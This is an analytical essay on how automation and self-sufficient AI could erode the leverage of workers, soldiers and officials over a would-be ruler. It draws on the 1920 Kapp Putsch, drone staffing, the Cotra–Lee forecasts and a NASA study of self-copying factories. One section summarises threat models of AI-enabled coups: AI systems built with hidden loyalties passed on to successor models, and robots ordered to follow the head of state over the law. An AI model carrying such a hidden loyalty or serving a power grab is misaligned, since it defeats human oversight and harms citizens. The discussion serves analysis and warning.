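If the owner needs only a fixed amount of output, more efficient software can make up for hardware wear for quite a while. If 20% of the remaining hardware wears out each year, a 25% annual gain in software efficiency is enough, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. After ten years without replacement, 11% of the hardware would remain, and the software would have to be about nine times as efficient as at the start. If efficiency grew 1.8 times a year, it would reach that level in roughly four years. That pace may not last, especially if research slows once the owner stops competing, but it is far above the 25% needed. The hardware would eventually run out, and a data centre reduced to a tenth of its chips would be vulnerable to a single fire or flood.

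Whether a fixed amount of capital is enough depends on what the power base is for. Reading a population's messages and guarding a list of buildings are jobs of roughly constant size. A ruler who faced nobody with comparable machines could build enough capacity for them, plus a generous margin and a warehouse of spares, and then stop. The builders would lose their leverage at that point, and the chip workers would lose theirs soon after. An army can't settle on a fixed amount, because the drones and computers it needs depend on how many the other side has. Like a company competing with others, it has to keep building for as long as its rivals do.

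This makes rivalry between the powerful one of the main things that would protect builders, although rivalry is dangerous in other ways. If the two governments in the example above agreed to stop expanding, each would go from 700 builders to 200. The agreement would make peace more likely, but it would weaken the builders' bargaining position. A world government or a single dominant state would need builders least.

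A ruler with no foreign rivals could still face domestic ones. Cao and colleagues' system cost less than many cars. Fortune (2025) reported on a Yardeni Research note about networks that pool unused chips in homes, offices and universities. These networks can be slower than a single data centre but keep running when some of the machines fail. If chips elsewhere kept improving while the ruler's stock aged, opponents could do more each year with the same money. To stay ahead, the ruler would have to keep building or control who could get chips, and controlling access takes customs officers, inspectors and police.

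## Soldiers, police and officials: the same distinction in enforcement

The people who enforce and administer a ruler's orders, such as police, inspectors and customs officers, are the classic ongoing dependency. Like technicians, they can refuse to work at any time, even if they have always obeyed before. In a crisis, the grace period after they refuse can be a few hours.

### Berlin, March 1920

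In early 1920 the German government was shrinking its army to comply with the Treaty of Versailles, and it ordered some of the Freikorps, volunteer units made up largely of former soldiers, to disband. General Walther von Lüttwitz, who commanded the troops around Berlin, and Wolfgang Kapp, an official from East Prussia, set out to overthrow the government. On the night of 12 March, about 5,000 men of the Ehrhardt Brigade marched on the capital. The defence minister asked his generals to stop them, and nearly all refused, on the principle that the army does not shoot at the army. The ministers fled and Kapp declared himself chancellor in the morning, so the first important refusal of the Kapp Putsch helped the plotters.

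The refusals that followed hurt the putschists. Arnold Brecht, a senior civil servant, had stayed behind in the Chancellery. In *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920* (1966), he recalled passing the ministers' call for a general strike to the press and then putting the office's metal stamps in his coat, because decrees without them had looked unconvincing after the revolution of 1918. When a man escorted by two soldiers with hand grenades asked whether he would work for the new chancellor, Brecht replied that he knew only the old one, and left with the stamps.

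Germans held a general strike against the Kapp-Lüttwitz putsch in March 1920. GHDI, an online archive of German historical documents, records that Berlin lost electricity, gas and water on 15 March. According to the historian Michael Schneider, 12 million people joined the strike. *Der Generalstreik gegen den Kapp-Lüttwitz-Putsch im März 1920* (Schneider, 2021) describes a country without trains, post, telephone exchanges or newspapers. National and Prussian officials refused to follow Kapp, and the central bank would not pay out his soldiers' wages. Kapp offered the unions a place in his government. When their leader, Carl Legien, turned him down, Kapp threatened strike leaders and pickets with summary execution, and Freikorps soldiers did fire on strikers in several places. The strike went on, and Kapp gave up on 17 March.

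Kapp had no stockpiles to live on and could not replace 12 million strikers. But the strikers' families had no water either, so a better-prepared regime might have outlasted the strike.

Historians disagree about who deserves credit for defeating the coup. *Die Einheit der Arbeiterbewegung rettete die junge Republik*, a literature review by Czitrich-Stahl and Holze in a Marxist journal, reports that West German scholars mostly followed a 1967 book by Johannes Erger. Erger argued that civil servants had defeated the coup by refusing and delaying, and that the strike alone was too weak. East German historians credited the Communist Party, which was far too small to have defeated the coup and had at first rejected the strike call. Each account suited the state in which it was written. Brecht gave equal weight to the shallowness of the plot, the workers' resistance and the loyalty of most top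 ministry officials, who were his own colleagues.

Not all officials were loyal. Many in the eastern provinces sided with Kapp, and Prussia later removed 88 county administrators and six higher-ranking officials for being willing to follow him. Some historians describe many of the others as sympathetic but waiting to see who would win. If that is right, the two refusals can't really be separated, because officials who saw the capital lose electricity had good reason to expect Kapp to lose.

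The unions stayed out until 23 March to win political reforms, but the government broke most of the promises that ended the strike. Hans von Seeckt, who had been unwilling to use troops against the plotters, became head of the army. In the Ruhr, where armed workers kept fighting, the government sent in troops, including some units that had taken part in the putsch. Human soldiers can be a check on a ruler, but they choose whom they protect, and soldiers who would not shoot at other soldiers in Berlin had few qualms about shooting at workers.

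### Loyalty as a design decision

Kapp had to win people's support on Saturday and still have it on Monday. Forethought describes how automated forces could remove that problem. Whether a robot soldier obeys an illegal order depends on choices people made before it was deployed. A ruler would need engineers to train the system and decide whose orders take priority, officials to test and buy it, and crews to build and install it. After that, the ruler would not have to persuade anyone again, so a one-time need for the consent of designers, buyers and builders would have replaced the ongoing need for soldiers' consent.

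The people who build military robots would not have to support a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first. When the two conflict, the robots sometimes follow the head of state. The engineers who left the question open were making an ordinary design decision in a hurry, and may have had no more reason to refuse than the electricians who wire a data centre. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a 2025 interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson said that under current American law it might be completely legal to program such robots to follow the president's instructions.

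Forethought's more extreme scenario needs even fewer people. The head of a leading AI company could have the company's AI systems build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to the one after that, until armies were using AI systems with the same loyalty. Forethought thought this would be very hard to do unnoticed with 2025 systems, but expects it to become easier once AI systems do most of the work of developing their successors, because few people would still be involved who could notice.

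A ruler might not have to automate the whole army either. Forethought cites a coup in Dahomey in 1967 that took 60 soldiers and one in Ghana in 1981 that took ten. Davidson, citing a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, argues that soldiers want to be on the winning side and avoid killing each other, so a small group can succeed by convincing the rest that it has already won. Davidson also suggests that it would be enough if 10% of an automated force were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

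Kapp had one loyal brigade, and most of the army did nothing. That was enough to take Berlin but not to govern it, because he also needed railway workers, bank clerks and waterworks crews. Davidson accepts that a government needs this wider cooperation, and mentions a military government in Ghana that handed back power because too much of society would no longer cooperate. But he argues that sufficiently powerful AI could replace those people too.

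The order of automation therefore matters. A ruler with robot soldiers and human railway workers would still be vulnerable to a strike, as Kapp was, but his soldiers would not desert him. Lüttwitz's own commanders had abandoned him by the end. It is hard to say whether 12 million people would have kept striking against a force that would not desert.

### How many people a drone needs

Current military drones still need many people to run them. The best-documented example is the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed surveillance aircraft that the US Air Force flies by remote control. Its crew is a pilot and a sensor operator, who controls the cameras, but keeping one patrol going around the clock takes nearly 200 people, according to Creech Air Force Base's *Top 10 RPA myths busted*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* gives an older figure of about 170, and about 260 for the larger Global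 Hawk, including some 160 who analyse its images.

By a rough calculation, few of the staff are at the controls. Keeping two seats filled for all 8,760 hours of a year takes 17,520 hours of work. At 1,800 working hours per person, that is about ten people, or twenty if crews spent half their time on training and other duties. Twenty is a tenth of Creech's total, so software that flew the aircraft perfectly would leave most of the staff in place.

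The others include maintainers, intelligence staff and weather forecasters. Air Force Reserve Command counted more than 30 career fields behind the Predator and Reaper patrols when the Air Force was flying 60 patrols a day. At 170 to 200 people per patrol, that is 10,000 to 12,000 people. AI may soon replace many of the intelligence analysts, but probably not the maintainers.

These totals come from the Air Force itself, and a service that wants more staff has a reason to count generously. The official audits address the narrower question of whether there were enough crews. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020) that the Air Force had been short of both pilots and sensor operators since 2016. Shephard Media's *USAF RPA training falls short* puts the pilot shortfall at 332, or 20%, which implies a target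 of roughly 1,660. The training unit was also short of instructors. The Air Force had based the number it needed on a 49-day course, but the course had grown to 83 days, and officials temporarily shortened the training to cope.

American airmen can't lawfully strike, but they can leave when their term is up. The Air Force was paying bonuses to keep its drone crews, and officials worried that sensor operators would leave for better-paid private jobs. So drone operators have some leverage, and they seem to have used it to get money.

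The Air Force also wanted to need fewer people to operate its drones. In *Air Force Wants to Decrease Manning for Its UAVs* (2018), the general in charge of its training said he was working on a plan to collect more intelligence with fewer people and less money. By mid-2024 the shortage had ended. Officials told GAO that requirements had fallen and retention was high, so the end of the shortage doesn't show much about how far automation had gone.

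### Drones in war

The Reaper is an expensive aircraft that the Air Force expects to fly for years. Most drones in the war in Ukraine are small and cheap, and many of them destroy themselves when they hit a target. In 2023 analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. Ukraine's drone production has since grown to millions a year.

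At losses of 10,000 a month, a stock of 100,000 drones would be gone in ten months. That is a wear rate of 120% of the stock a year, four times the most pessimistic estimate for AI chips. In a war, the people who make drones are as much an ongoing need as the people who fly them, even though they are nominally builders. Designers are an ongoing need too, because each side keeps finding ways to jam the other's drones and last year's model may no longer work.

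Replacing lost drones can still take few workers. If building a drone and its parts takes ten hours of work, replacing 120,000 a year takes 1.2 million hours, or about 670 workers. Ten hours is a guess, and it leaves out the miners and chip makers further up the supply chain. Even so, a war that uses up machines quickly doesn't necessarily give many people leverage, especially if the factories are easy to automate.

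### Police work at home

Ruling an unarmed population uses up far less equipment than fighting a war. Police use weapons mostly as a threat, and a camera or an armoured car can last for years if nobody attacks it. Suppose a ruler has 10,000 police robots and loses 5% of them a year to accidents, damage and breakdowns. Replacing the losses for twenty years would take 10,000 spares, which the ruler could buy in one order. At Ukraine's rate of loss, it would take 240,000. A ruler who faced only domestic opponents might therefore need the manufacturers only once.

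In the past, repression has mainly depended on a continuous supply of labor. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff, or roughly one for every 180 people, plus a large network of informants. Much of their work was listening, reading and filing, which AI systems can increasingly do. The Stasi had enough equipment when the regime fell. On 9 October 1989 some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and thousands of police and soldiers let them pass because local commanders held back when no clear order came from Berlin.

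A stock of police machines lasts only while the opposition stays mostly unarmed. The Ruhr workers of 1920 had rifles and fought the army for weeks, and a foreign government can arm a rebellion. Against an armed opposition, machine losses could rise towards wartime levels after the ruler had let the factories close. The machines would also need mechanics for as long as they were in use.

### Records, software and passwords

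Administration also needs ongoing work, because its records go out of date. If 10% of people move house each year and nobody updates the register, 59% of the addresses are still right after five years and 35% after ten. Lists of opponents go out of date faster, because people join movements, leave them, change their names and learn what the authorities look for. Somebody has to keep deciding who counts as an opponent, and a ruler can do that personally for a few hundred people but not for a few million.

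Clerks used to do most of this updating, and they could do it slowly or badly, as some of Kapp's officials did. Now people do much of it without meaning to, when they use a phone, pay by card or file a tax return. They could refuse by leaving their phones at home and paying in cash, but millions would have to do it together, and anyone who did it alone would stand out.

Maintaining software is more like fighting a war than policing, because opponents keep looking for weaknesses in it. Forethought warns that if one AI company designed most of an army's systems, those systems might share flaws that would let one attacker disable or take over many of them at once. Someone has to find and repair such flaws for as long as the software is in use, though AI could do much of that work.

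Judgement may be harder to hand over to AI systems. Forethought notes that they will by default have less information about their circumstances than people do and will be easier to fool. A ruler could exploit this by giving an automated police force false reports of a terrorist plot. Opponents could also feed it false reports, and to catch these the ruler would need people or other AI systems to check the information the force was using.

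The modern equivalents of Brecht's stamps are the passwords and digital keys that let an official issue payments or orders. An official who withholds them may delay a new regime, but only until it issues new ones. Kapp could have had new stamps cut within days, but he lasted less than a week.

### What nobody has tried

No state has come close to automating its soldiers, police and officials to the degree Forethought describes, so there is no record of how such a force behaves when someone orders it to act against its own citizens. The evidence on how people respond to such orders comes from a few cases, each with its own peculiarities. Kapp's plot, for example, was hasty and badly supported, so its collapse can't show what a well-prepared ruler would need.

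The drone figures have the opposite weakness. The Air Force built its patrols around human crews and analysts, and a force designed from the start to need few people might manage with far fewer than 200 per patrol. The Reaper has also flown mostly where the enemy had little ability to shoot it down, so a contested war may require more people. Better evidence would come from a force whose maintenance staff shrank along with its flight crews, or from a tax office or police force that kept working normally through a long strike by its own staff.

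## When machines can run and rebuild themselves

A police robot needs mechanics, and the mechanics need spare parts that other people make. Both needs last until machines can do the repairs, make the parts and build their own replacements. An owner whose machines could do all of that would have no ongoing dependencies, and the grace period after everyone stopped work would never end.

### A test for self-sufficiency

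Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, defined a self-sufficient AI population as AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. To stay powered, the AI systems would have to operate robots that maintain the grid and the buildings. At first they could multiply by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, print chips on the wafers and build new power stations. They would also have to find substitutes for materials that ran out and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

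Cotra thought that such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten, by early 2036. The test covers what machines actually do as well as what they could do. If AI systems were able to run power stations but companies still employed people to run them, the systems might fail the test, because the power could go out before they had built enough robots. Cotra doesn't expect this gap between ability and use to last more than a couple of years, since AI companies and chip makers would have strong commercial reasons to automate their own work and would face little regulation.

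A would-be ruler who only wants to hold on to power could manage with less than this, since he doesn't need growth or new science and can live on stockpiles for a while. But he has only what lies inside one territory and what foreigners will sell, whereas Cotra's AI systems would inherit every mine and factory on Earth. No country today makes every machine and material that an advanced chip plant uses. A machine population that passed the test could also run without its owner, so a ruler who had dispensed with all human helpers would depend entirely on the machines' obedience.

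Self-sufficiency also comes in degrees. In a later post on the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra asked how much output a sector would lose if all the people in it stopped work. In every major sector, the loss has always been 100%. Tractors and harvesters greatly increase what farmers can grow, but they stand idle without farmers. In Cotra's terms, a sector reaches "adequacy" when the loss first drops below 100%, "parity" when it would lose more without its AI systems than without its people, and "supremacy" when it would produce more without people, as in chess, where a human partner adds nothing to a computer.

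Adequacy may be the most important of these thresholds for leverage. Once machines could keep a twentieth of a data centre's capacity running by themselves, a ruler who needed only that much to run the police could survive a total walkout, even if everyone else's service collapsed. Cotra thinks AI research is already very close to adequacy, but that the production of chips, power and robots will reach it later, because AI systems must first learn the physical skills and then get enough robots to use them.

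### Ten years or fifty

In Cotra and Lee's debate, Timothy Lee gave self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. Lee's median was 50 years, with a 10% to 20% chance that it never arrives. Lee based much of this forecast on watching earlier robots. Six years before the debate, Lee had reported on Starship's delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels that carried lunch around a university campus at four miles an hour. They worked well, and Lee wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots aren't everywhere, even though Lee doesn't think they needed any major breakthrough.

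Lee learned something similar from self-driving cars. Waymo's software could handle 99% of cases about a decade ago, but nobody could predict how long reaching 99.99% would take. A robot that performs 1,000 actions a day makes ten mistakes a day at 99% reliability, so it needs someone nearby all the time. At 99.99%, it makes one mistake every ten days and could probably work a night shift alone.

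Lee had more specific doubts about humanoid robots. The human hand has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it, which is harder for a robot than dancing. Robots also break, and Lee thought nobody would find one worth buying if it had to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow had worn down.

Durability matters even more for self-sufficiency than for profit. Suppose that building one robot takes *h* hours of robot work, including the mining, the chip-making and the upkeep of the factories, and that a robot works for *H* hours before it wears out. Then

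*successors each robot can build = H / h*

Suppose building a robot takes 2,000 hours of robot labor, a figure invented for illustration. A robot that runs day and night for a week before failing does 168 hours of work, about a twelfth of what a successor requires, so the population dies out. A robot that runs for a year could build more than four successors. In any self-sufficient system, each robot has to do enough work in its lifetime to build more than one successor.

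Another of Lee's reasons was scale. Lee estimated that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a first working prototype to the 100 million or billion cheap, repairable robots that could replace people. That prototype doesn't exist yet. Lee also pointed to the scattered odd jobs in mines and crawl spaces and the undocumented know-how in chip plants.

Cotra's main reply was that software limits the robots more than hardware does. Companies were already making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and if poor software was the main reason these were useless, better software could quickly make a large stock of them useful. Cotra expected general-purpose robots to learn the odd jobs together, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time from very broad training. Chip makers can't meet the demand for AI chips, so companies have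 a strong reason to train robots to work in chip plants. Cotra also didn't want to rely on humanoid robots alone. Very capable AI systems might direct laboratory work to produce tiny, partly biological machines that could copy themselves without robot hands.

Lee allowed that enough clever AI would probably find some such route, but thought it might take decades. The two were closer on humanoid robots than their dates suggest, since both wanted to watch the robots' numbers, capabilities and cost. Lee conceded that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs, and said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots would be a sign of having been wrong.

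The deeper disagreement between Lee and Cotra is about the last few percent of the work. Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job with specialised machines, hire a person for the rest and then expand. Each step would make money without leading to self-sufficiency. Cotra expects general-purpose machines to take over the rest. Delivery robots and self-driving cars support Lee's view, but neither could take on a new task, the ability Cotra's forecast depends on.

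### Workers who follow an AI's instructions

Because the last few percent may take so long, an AI could reach the weaker milestone that Cotra and Lee discussed, needing only a thousand unskilled people to follow its instructions, well before full self-sufficiency. Cotra imagined these people working alongside millions of robots and doing only the leftover tasks, like the workers in an almost fully automated factory who pick things up and put them down. Lee guessed that the AI would need tens of millions of people, but acknowledged that it could be millions or hundreds of millions. Lee also argued that if a thousand were enough, the AI wouldn't need people at all, because it could use robots that broke down every week and keep replacing them.

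Workers could lose leverage long before their numbers fall, because instructions through an earpiece would shorten training even more than good manuals would. If a plant loses $5 million for each idle day, replacing the crew in three days instead of two years would cut the cost of a walkout from about $3.7 billion to $15 million, even though the owner would employ as many people as before.

It also becomes much harder for workers to organise a refusal that matters. If an owner needs *N* workers and *P* people are able to do the job, the work stops only when fewer than *N* of them are willing, so

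*share of capable people who must refuse = more than 1 − N/P*

Suppose a country needs 10 million skilled workers and has 11 million. If just over 9% of them refuse to work, it has too few. If AI instructions let any of 100 million adults do the same jobs, a shortage would require more than 90% of them to refuse. Strikers have always risked being replaced, but usually most people couldn't do their jobs.

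Coercion would also work better. In 1978 the shah's soldiers could guard Iran's oil wells but couldn't run them. They might have been able to if machines had instructed them through earpieces. People who are forced to work can hide what they know or do the job badly. Hiding what they know would no longer help if machines supplied the knowledge, and the machines' cameras would make deliberately bad work easier to detect.

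But spoken instructions can't give someone a welder's steady hands, and an AI system can only advise on what the camera shows it. Distance would still protect some workers from being replaced, since someone who lives a thousand miles from the mine can't start work there today. If Lee is right that the work needs tens of millions of people, a refusal on the scale of Germany's in 1920 could still stop it. Lee hoped that people wouldn't put up with such an arrangement.

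Meta's data centres may offer an early sign of workers becoming easier to replace. In Novara Media's *Meta Tests Robots That Could Replace Human Workers at Data Centres* (2026), a worker says that the company no longer wants people who can do complex troubleshooting and prefers "smart hands", meaning staff just capable enough to follow an AI system's instructions. A Meta spokesman replied that the company was hiring and training and needed "more workers, not fewer". The worker's account is one person's opinion, but both statements could be true, because a company can hire more people while each of them becomes easier to replace.

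### The industrial explosion

Forethought's researchers expect AI-directed labour to be the beginning of something larger, which they call the industrial explosion. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss three phases:

1. AI systems direct human labour.
2. Robots and factories build more robots and factories without human workers, as "autonomous replicators".
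3. Machines build things with atomic precision.

Demand for workers could be higher than ever during the first phase, because there would be plenty of machine intelligence but few robots to do physical work. Wages might rise even as each worker's leverage fell. The need for human labor would end in the second phase. The third phase would matter less for leverage, since nobody would have any work left to withhold, but it would widen the gap between the machines' owners and everyone else.

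The two researchers think the case for runaway growth is stronger in physical industry than in software. One reason to agree is that twice as many factories can make roughly twice as many robots, but a doubled workforce of programmers may run out of easy improvements. The researchers also discuss a physical economy that doubles every week, and the limits that natural resources would set. Growth at that speed could only be a short burst, because 10,000 tonnes of machines doubling every week would reach more than half the mass of the Moon in a year.

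Money may push companies towards the second phase. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. That assumes the robot works around the clock, reaching the necessary 1,000 hours in six weeks, and never needs a repair. At 40 hours a week, it would take 25 weeks. That would still be a very quick return, but repairs could spoil it, as Lee's robot with the bad elbow shows.

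Davidson and MacAskill also ask whether authoritarian governments would have an advantage in building industry, and could win that race even if they lose the race to build advanced AI. A government that can order people to work and take over land has less need to bargain with workers or nearby residents. If authoritarian governments do have this advantage, the transition could go fastest where workers already have the least leverage.

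### Closure and the missing 1%

The second phase requires machines that can make all of their own parts. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, eds., 1982), the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon to dig up soil, make parts from it and build copies of itself. If each factory took a year to build one copy, there would be 512 factories in the tenth working year.

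The study called the central difficulty "closure". A system has full closure if it can supply itself with every material, part and assembly technique that it uses. Self-reproduction is easy without this requirement. The study gave the example of a robot that copies itself just by inserting a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot. Closure measures how much of the work the machines do themselves and how much is supplied from outside.

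The study's chapter on *Feasibility* divides closure into matter, energy and information. Information closure means that the system can control its own operations, and the team thought that people or computers on Earth might have to help with that. AI has probably made its greatest progress on this part of the problem. Matter is harder, because every machine a factory adds in order to make a missing part has parts of its own. If a design starts with *n* parts and each part requires on average *r* new ones, then

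*total parts = n + nr + nr² + … = n / (1 − r)*, as long as *r* is less than 1

A design that starts with 10,000 parts grows to 20,000 if *r* is 0.5 and to a million if *r* is 0.99. If *r* is 1 or more, the list never ends. The world's industry shows that a finite set of machines can, with people's help, make every machine in the set. The team noted that nobody knew how small such a set could be.

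Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had concluded that a system could make 90% to 96% of what it needed, a share known as its closure. The team called the rest "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light and hard to make. It also calculated how much lunar soil would have to be processed to supply the chemical elements for three machine designs. All three reached 90% closure with between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine. Full closure took 45 kilograms for the design with 18 elements and 2,984 for the one with 84. Ores on Earth are richer than lunar soil, so these figures don't apply here, but the difference between the two designs suggests that full closure would be easier with machines made from fewer elements.

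How much the missing parts matter depends on what the owner wants. Suppose a ruler's machines weigh 10,000 tonnes in all, 10% wear out each year, and the system can make 99% of its own weight. The other 1% is chips and bearings from abroad. Replacing worn-out machines takes 1,000 tonnes of new ones a year, including 10 tonnes of foreign parts. Ten years' supply of those parts would weigh 100 tonnes, which a few lorries could carry.

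Suppose the ruler wants the stock of machines to double every year. Over ten years the system would have to build about 10 million tonnes of machines, including some 100,000 tonnes of foreign parts, a thousand times as much as before. Nobody could stockpile that much. If the suppliers refused to sell, growth would stop within weeks or months, even though the system could still make 99% of its parts by weight. A ruler who can't make the remaining 1% might therefore keep power at home for a decade but fall behind rivals who grow faster.

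Measuring by weight also makes the gap look smaller than it is, because closing the last 1% would mean building and staffing chip plants like Micron's. The chips that run the AI systems are vitamin parts, and may well be the last ones machines learn to make without people.

### Robots at work in late 2026

Chip makers are now trying to use robots for some of that work. According to The Korea Herald's *Boston Dynamics to deploy robots at GlobalFoundries' chip plants* (2026), the American chip maker will use Spot, a four-legged robot, at plants in the United States, Germany and Singapore, and will begin testing a humanoid robot, Atlas, in early 2027. Spot reads gauges and measures temperatures on pumps, motors and gas equipment, but a person still has to fix any faults it finds. 최 (2026), in *자동차 공장 밖으로 나온 아틀라스…글로벌파운드리 반도체 팹 투입*, reported that two Spots in Singapore had walked about 900 kilometres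 since April, carried out more than 90,000 inspections and completed 99% of their missions. If the inspections failed at the same rate as the missions, that would be about 900 failures, or about four a day.

*Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company has set up a group to put robots in its plants. The group will probably start with preventive maintenance, which still depends heavily on engineers and gives a small number of operators a lot of leverage. Chip makers are also preparing to use robots from many suppliers. *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging* (Uko, 2026) describes an effort to agree on charging equipment that would work with any maker's robots. Cooperation between rivals on such a standard suggests that they expect to use robots regularly.

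The best-documented trials in data centres are Meta's. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* that a pair of two-armed robots has been practising cable work at the company's site in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. They are slower than technicians, and people supervise them. Meta is also testing machines that restart servers and reseat hardware. One Meta worker estimated that a successful cable robot could take over up to 80% of the workload in some jobs.

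tbreak, a technology site, gives examples of the other 20%. The robots need people to open doors for them and guide them between buildings, and they struggle with cables on the floor. The camera on a robot that checks for failures can't tell red indicator lights from green ones. Most of these problems look easy to fix, with automatic doors or a better camera, and an owner building a new data centre could avoid them in the design. A Microsoft research team has already used two robot arms on tangled cables, with one clearing a path while the other plugs in a connector. But somebody has to be in the building as long as any such problem remains.

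Construction is further behind. Machines can mark out floor plans, tie steel reinforcing bars and drive piles for solar farms, and some mines use driverless trucks, but each does one job at a site that people have prepared. A building site changes every day, which makes it much harder for a robot than a server hall where the racks stay put. Owners may be able to run a data centre without people before they can build one that way, so maintenance crews could lose their leverage before construction crews do.

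Sales of humanoid robots, the figure Lee wanted to watch, are rising fast, but estimates of the total vary. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports that the market research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists other estimates, from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body put China's figure above 40,000. The highest numbers come from organisations that promote the industry, so the lower ones are probably more accurate.

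At IDC's rate, makers would ship about 50,000 robots this year. If shipments then doubled every year, total shipments would pass 100 million, the lower of Lee's two figures, in 2036, though only about half of those robots would still be working if each lasted a year. If shipments quadrupled every year, which is slower than the latest growth, the total would reach that figure in 2032. Few trends continue like this for a decade, but Cotra's date no longer looks impossible on the numbers alone.

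Lee's warning sign has appeared in the number of robots, but much less in what they do. 杨 (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*, reported that more than 60% of the 22,000 robots in another firm's count went to entertainment, education, research and the collection of training data. Another 19% worked as guides and shop assistants. Manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%, or about 4,000 robots between them. Some of these do real work on lines that make electronics and car parts.

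### The people who build the first robots

No robots in these trials build other robots from start to finish. The NASA team planned to reach that point in steps. Its first robot would assemble a copy of itself from finished parts, a later version would make the parts from metal bars and sheets, and the last would start from ore. Until machines can do all of this, people have to make the first generation of robots, which is the clearest case of a one-time dependency. If people built 10,000 robots that could copy themselves once a year, there would be about 10 million robots after ten years, and people would have made one in a thousand of them.

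The people who build the last robots that need human builders could briefly have enormous leverage. If the stock of robots doubles every year, a strike that delays the first generation by a year leaves the owner with half as many robots at every later date. A strike after the robots have started to copy themselves would do the owner almost no harm. Concrete crews also lose their leverage over a plant when it opens, but they can move to the next site, and these builders may not have one.

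The workers who build robots are unlikely to use their leverage against a would-be ruler. Most of the robots they make today are used in stage shows or classrooms, and two Chinese companies, AgiBot and Unitree, share about three-quarters of the market, so a strike at one would mainly help the other. The people who teach the robots are in a similar position. Many humanoid robots go to data-collection centres, where people show them how to do tasks. A technician who demonstrates a repair well enough for a machine to copy it turns an ongoing dependency on people into a one-time one, usually for an ordinary day's pay.

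The last need for people may end without anyone noticing. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AI systems do most of the research, robots do much of the physical work, and it isn't clear how irreplaceable the few remaining people are. Rare faults would make it hard to test whether people are still needed. If a fault that machines couldn't fix came up once every two years on average, an owner would have to run the system without people for six years to have a 95% chance of seeing one. An owner who sent everyone home after one year without such a fault could be badly wrong, and so could workers who believed they were still essential. Both sides would have to bargain without knowing how much harm a refusal to work would do.

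## Whether temporary leverage can secure lasting protection

An owner who badly needed people to build the first self-copying robots would probably promise them a generous deal, perhaps a share of the gains for life. But once the robots could copy themselves, the owner would no longer need those people and could break the promise without consequence.

### Why promises about later are hard to believe

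Economists call it a commitment problem when nobody believes a promise because the person making it will later have no reason to keep it. Acemoglu and Robinson used this problem in *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001) to explain why ruling elites have sometimes given poor people the vote.

In one model, a rich elite sets the taxes and the poor can threaten a revolution. A revolution destroys part of a year's income, so the poor find one worth attempting only in a recession, when there is less to lose. The elite can respond by taxing itself and giving the poor the money, but it stops paying when the recession ends and the threat disappears. The poor can foresee this, so they count only the payments they expect while times are bad. If those are too small to prevent a revolution, the elite has to offer the vote. The poor outnumber the rich, so they can then set the taxes themselves, even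 after the recession ends.

One result is that the elite can more easily avoid extending the vote when recessions are more frequent, because a recurring threat makes its promises of money believable. Seoul's concrete drivers can keep making a similar threat as long as new buildings are going up. A guarantee therefore matters most to people who will have leverage only once.

The political scientist Robert Powell found the same mechanism behind some wars. As Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains, a state that is strong today but expects a rival to overtake it may attack now, although both would do better with a deal. The stronger side fights if

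*what it can secure by fighting > the most the rival can give now + the most the rival can credibly promise for later*

The last term is small if the rival will soon be strong enough to take nearly everything, so the danger comes from large, rapid shifts in power. Powell notes in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* that strikes pose a similar puzzle. They cost both sides money, so in principle the two could skip the strike and agree on the terms it would have produced.

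### Two years of leverage

Suppose that an owner needs a group of builders for two years and promises them 20 a year for ever, on top of their ordinary wages. The units could be millions of dollars. With a discount factor of 0.9, the builders value a payment due next year at 90% of the same payment today, and one due the year after at 81%. The whole promise is worth

*20 + 20 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.9² + … = 20 / (1 − 0.9) = 200*

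The owner has a reason to make only the first two payments, which are worth 20 + 18 = 38. It could pay more while it still needs the builders, but if it can pay at most 30 a year, the credible payments are worth 30 + 27 = 57. The remaining 143 needs a guarantee that lasts after construction ends.

The whole project may fail if the builders can't trust the owner's promise. Suppose the finished plant is worth 500 to the owner, but its machines would take over other work the builders do, costing them 80. If the builders could trust the promise of 200, they would gain 120 and the owner 300. If they can count on only 57, they do better by refusing, and both sides lose the gain.

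The gap shrinks if the owner needs the builders for longer. Over *N* years, the credible payments are worth *30 × (1 − 0.9^N) / 0.1*.

| Years the owner needs the builders | Credible payments | Part of the 200 that needs a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57 | 143 |
| 5 | 123 | 77 |
| 8 | 171 | 29 |
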